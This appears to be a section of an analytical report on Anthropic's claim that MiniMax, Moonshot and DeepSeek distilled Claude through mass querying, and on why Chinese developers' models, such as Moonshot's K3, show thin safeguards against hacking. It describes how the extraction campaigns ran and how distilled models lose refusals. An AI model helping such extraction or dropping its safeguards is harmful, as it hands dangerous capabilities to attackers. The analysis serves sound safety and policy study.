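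Anthropic said MiniMax mostly had Claude write software and use tools. Anthropic caught this campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot used Claude for programming, data analysis, computer use and images, and later concentrated on reconstructing the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

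Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, payment and account patterns, and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Some other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and used the accusation to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. American officials made a similar accusation about K3 in July, and Moonshot denied it.

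If the numbers are right, copying was very cheap. Suppose each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output. At $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot later charged for K3's output, the total would be:

13 million × 2,000 tokens = 26 billion tokens, or about $390,000

The actual cost would depend on the reseller's prices and the length of the prompts, which can be very long in programming work. Even several million dollars would be small compared with the $297 million MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. Both a company short of money and a rich company short of time have reason to save in this way. MiniMax had listed its shares the month before Anthropic made the accusation, so it was not close to bankruptcy then, although Anthropic did not say when the campaign began.

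Anthropic also argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that the danger grows if the copier publishes the weights. The first point makes sense because a company that collects millions of examples of Claude writing software will have very few of Claude refusing to help with a weapon, so its own model learns to write software without learning to refuse dangerous requests.

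But Moonshot can add refusals afterwards, and K2.6's results on RefusalBench suggest that it did. Distillation can even transfer some restraint if the developer wants it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains K3's weakness at hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from an Anthropic model that refuses advanced hacking requests, those answers would have contained few good examples of hacking. Anthropic's safeguards would then have slightly limited K3's abilities, even though K3 did not copy the refusals. This remains speculation, and Moonshot denies the distillation.

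### Whether lack of money explains thin safety work

Some safety tests cost very little to run. In The Last Ones, K3 could use at most 100 million tokens in each of ten attempts, or a billion in total. At Moonshot's highest list price, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. Building such a test costs much more, but Moonshot could have asked an outside group to run an existing one.

Safety staff would cost more, at about $2 million a year for ten specialists, based on the roughly $200,000 per employee that MiniMax spent in 2025. MiniMax and Moonshot could both afford that. But ten people would be around 3% of Moonshot's staff, a much larger share than at a big company, and they would not be working on the next model.

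DeepSeek did not depend on investors, and its founder had his own money and no targets to meet, so the company is a good test of whether financial pressure makes AI developers less cautious. Yet in 2025 CAISI found that its models lagged behind American ones in security and warned that their security shortcomings and censorship could put users at risk. The low refusal rates of Alibaba's Qwen3 Next and Amazon's Nova Pro also suggest that wealth alone does not make a company's models cautious.

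Z.ai released GLM-5.2 five months after listing in Hong Kong, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Moonshot launched K3 two months after raising over $2 billion, and the model evidently does not refuse to attack a network. There is no equally good measurement from before the funding. When CAISI tested Moonshot's K2 Thinking in November 2025, it reported the model's abilities and political censorship but not its willingness to help with hacking, so Moonshot may have improved in ways that nobody measured.

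Legal requirements seem to matter more. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to control its political content, and the more influential services must pass a security assessment before launch. No comparable rule required Moonshot to prove that K3 would refuse to attack a network. CAISI found that K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Some of this difference may come from the model's Chinese training data. It is also consistent with Moonshot working hardest on the answers that could lose it permission to operate in China.

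A model's strength also affects how much caution it needs. K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. A company could reasonably have thought that releasing the weaker model added little to what criminals already had. That argument was much weaker for K3, which could complete a whole simulated attack. Moonshot's decision to limit K3.1 Pro is consistent with the company becoming more cautious once the danger was harder to deny.

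The founders must also have had some influence. MiniMax and Moonshot were similar in age, size and funding, but only MiniMax signed the safety commitments, and Moonshot's K2.6 refused far more requests than MiniMax's models. Neither company was consistently more careful, so it is hard to attribute these differences to one founder caring more about risk.

Moonshot may still have had a financial reason to be cautious. When it limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, it was preparing to list its shares and already faced a threat of American sanctions. A serious cyberattack using its newest model could have ruined the listing and made sanctions much more likely.
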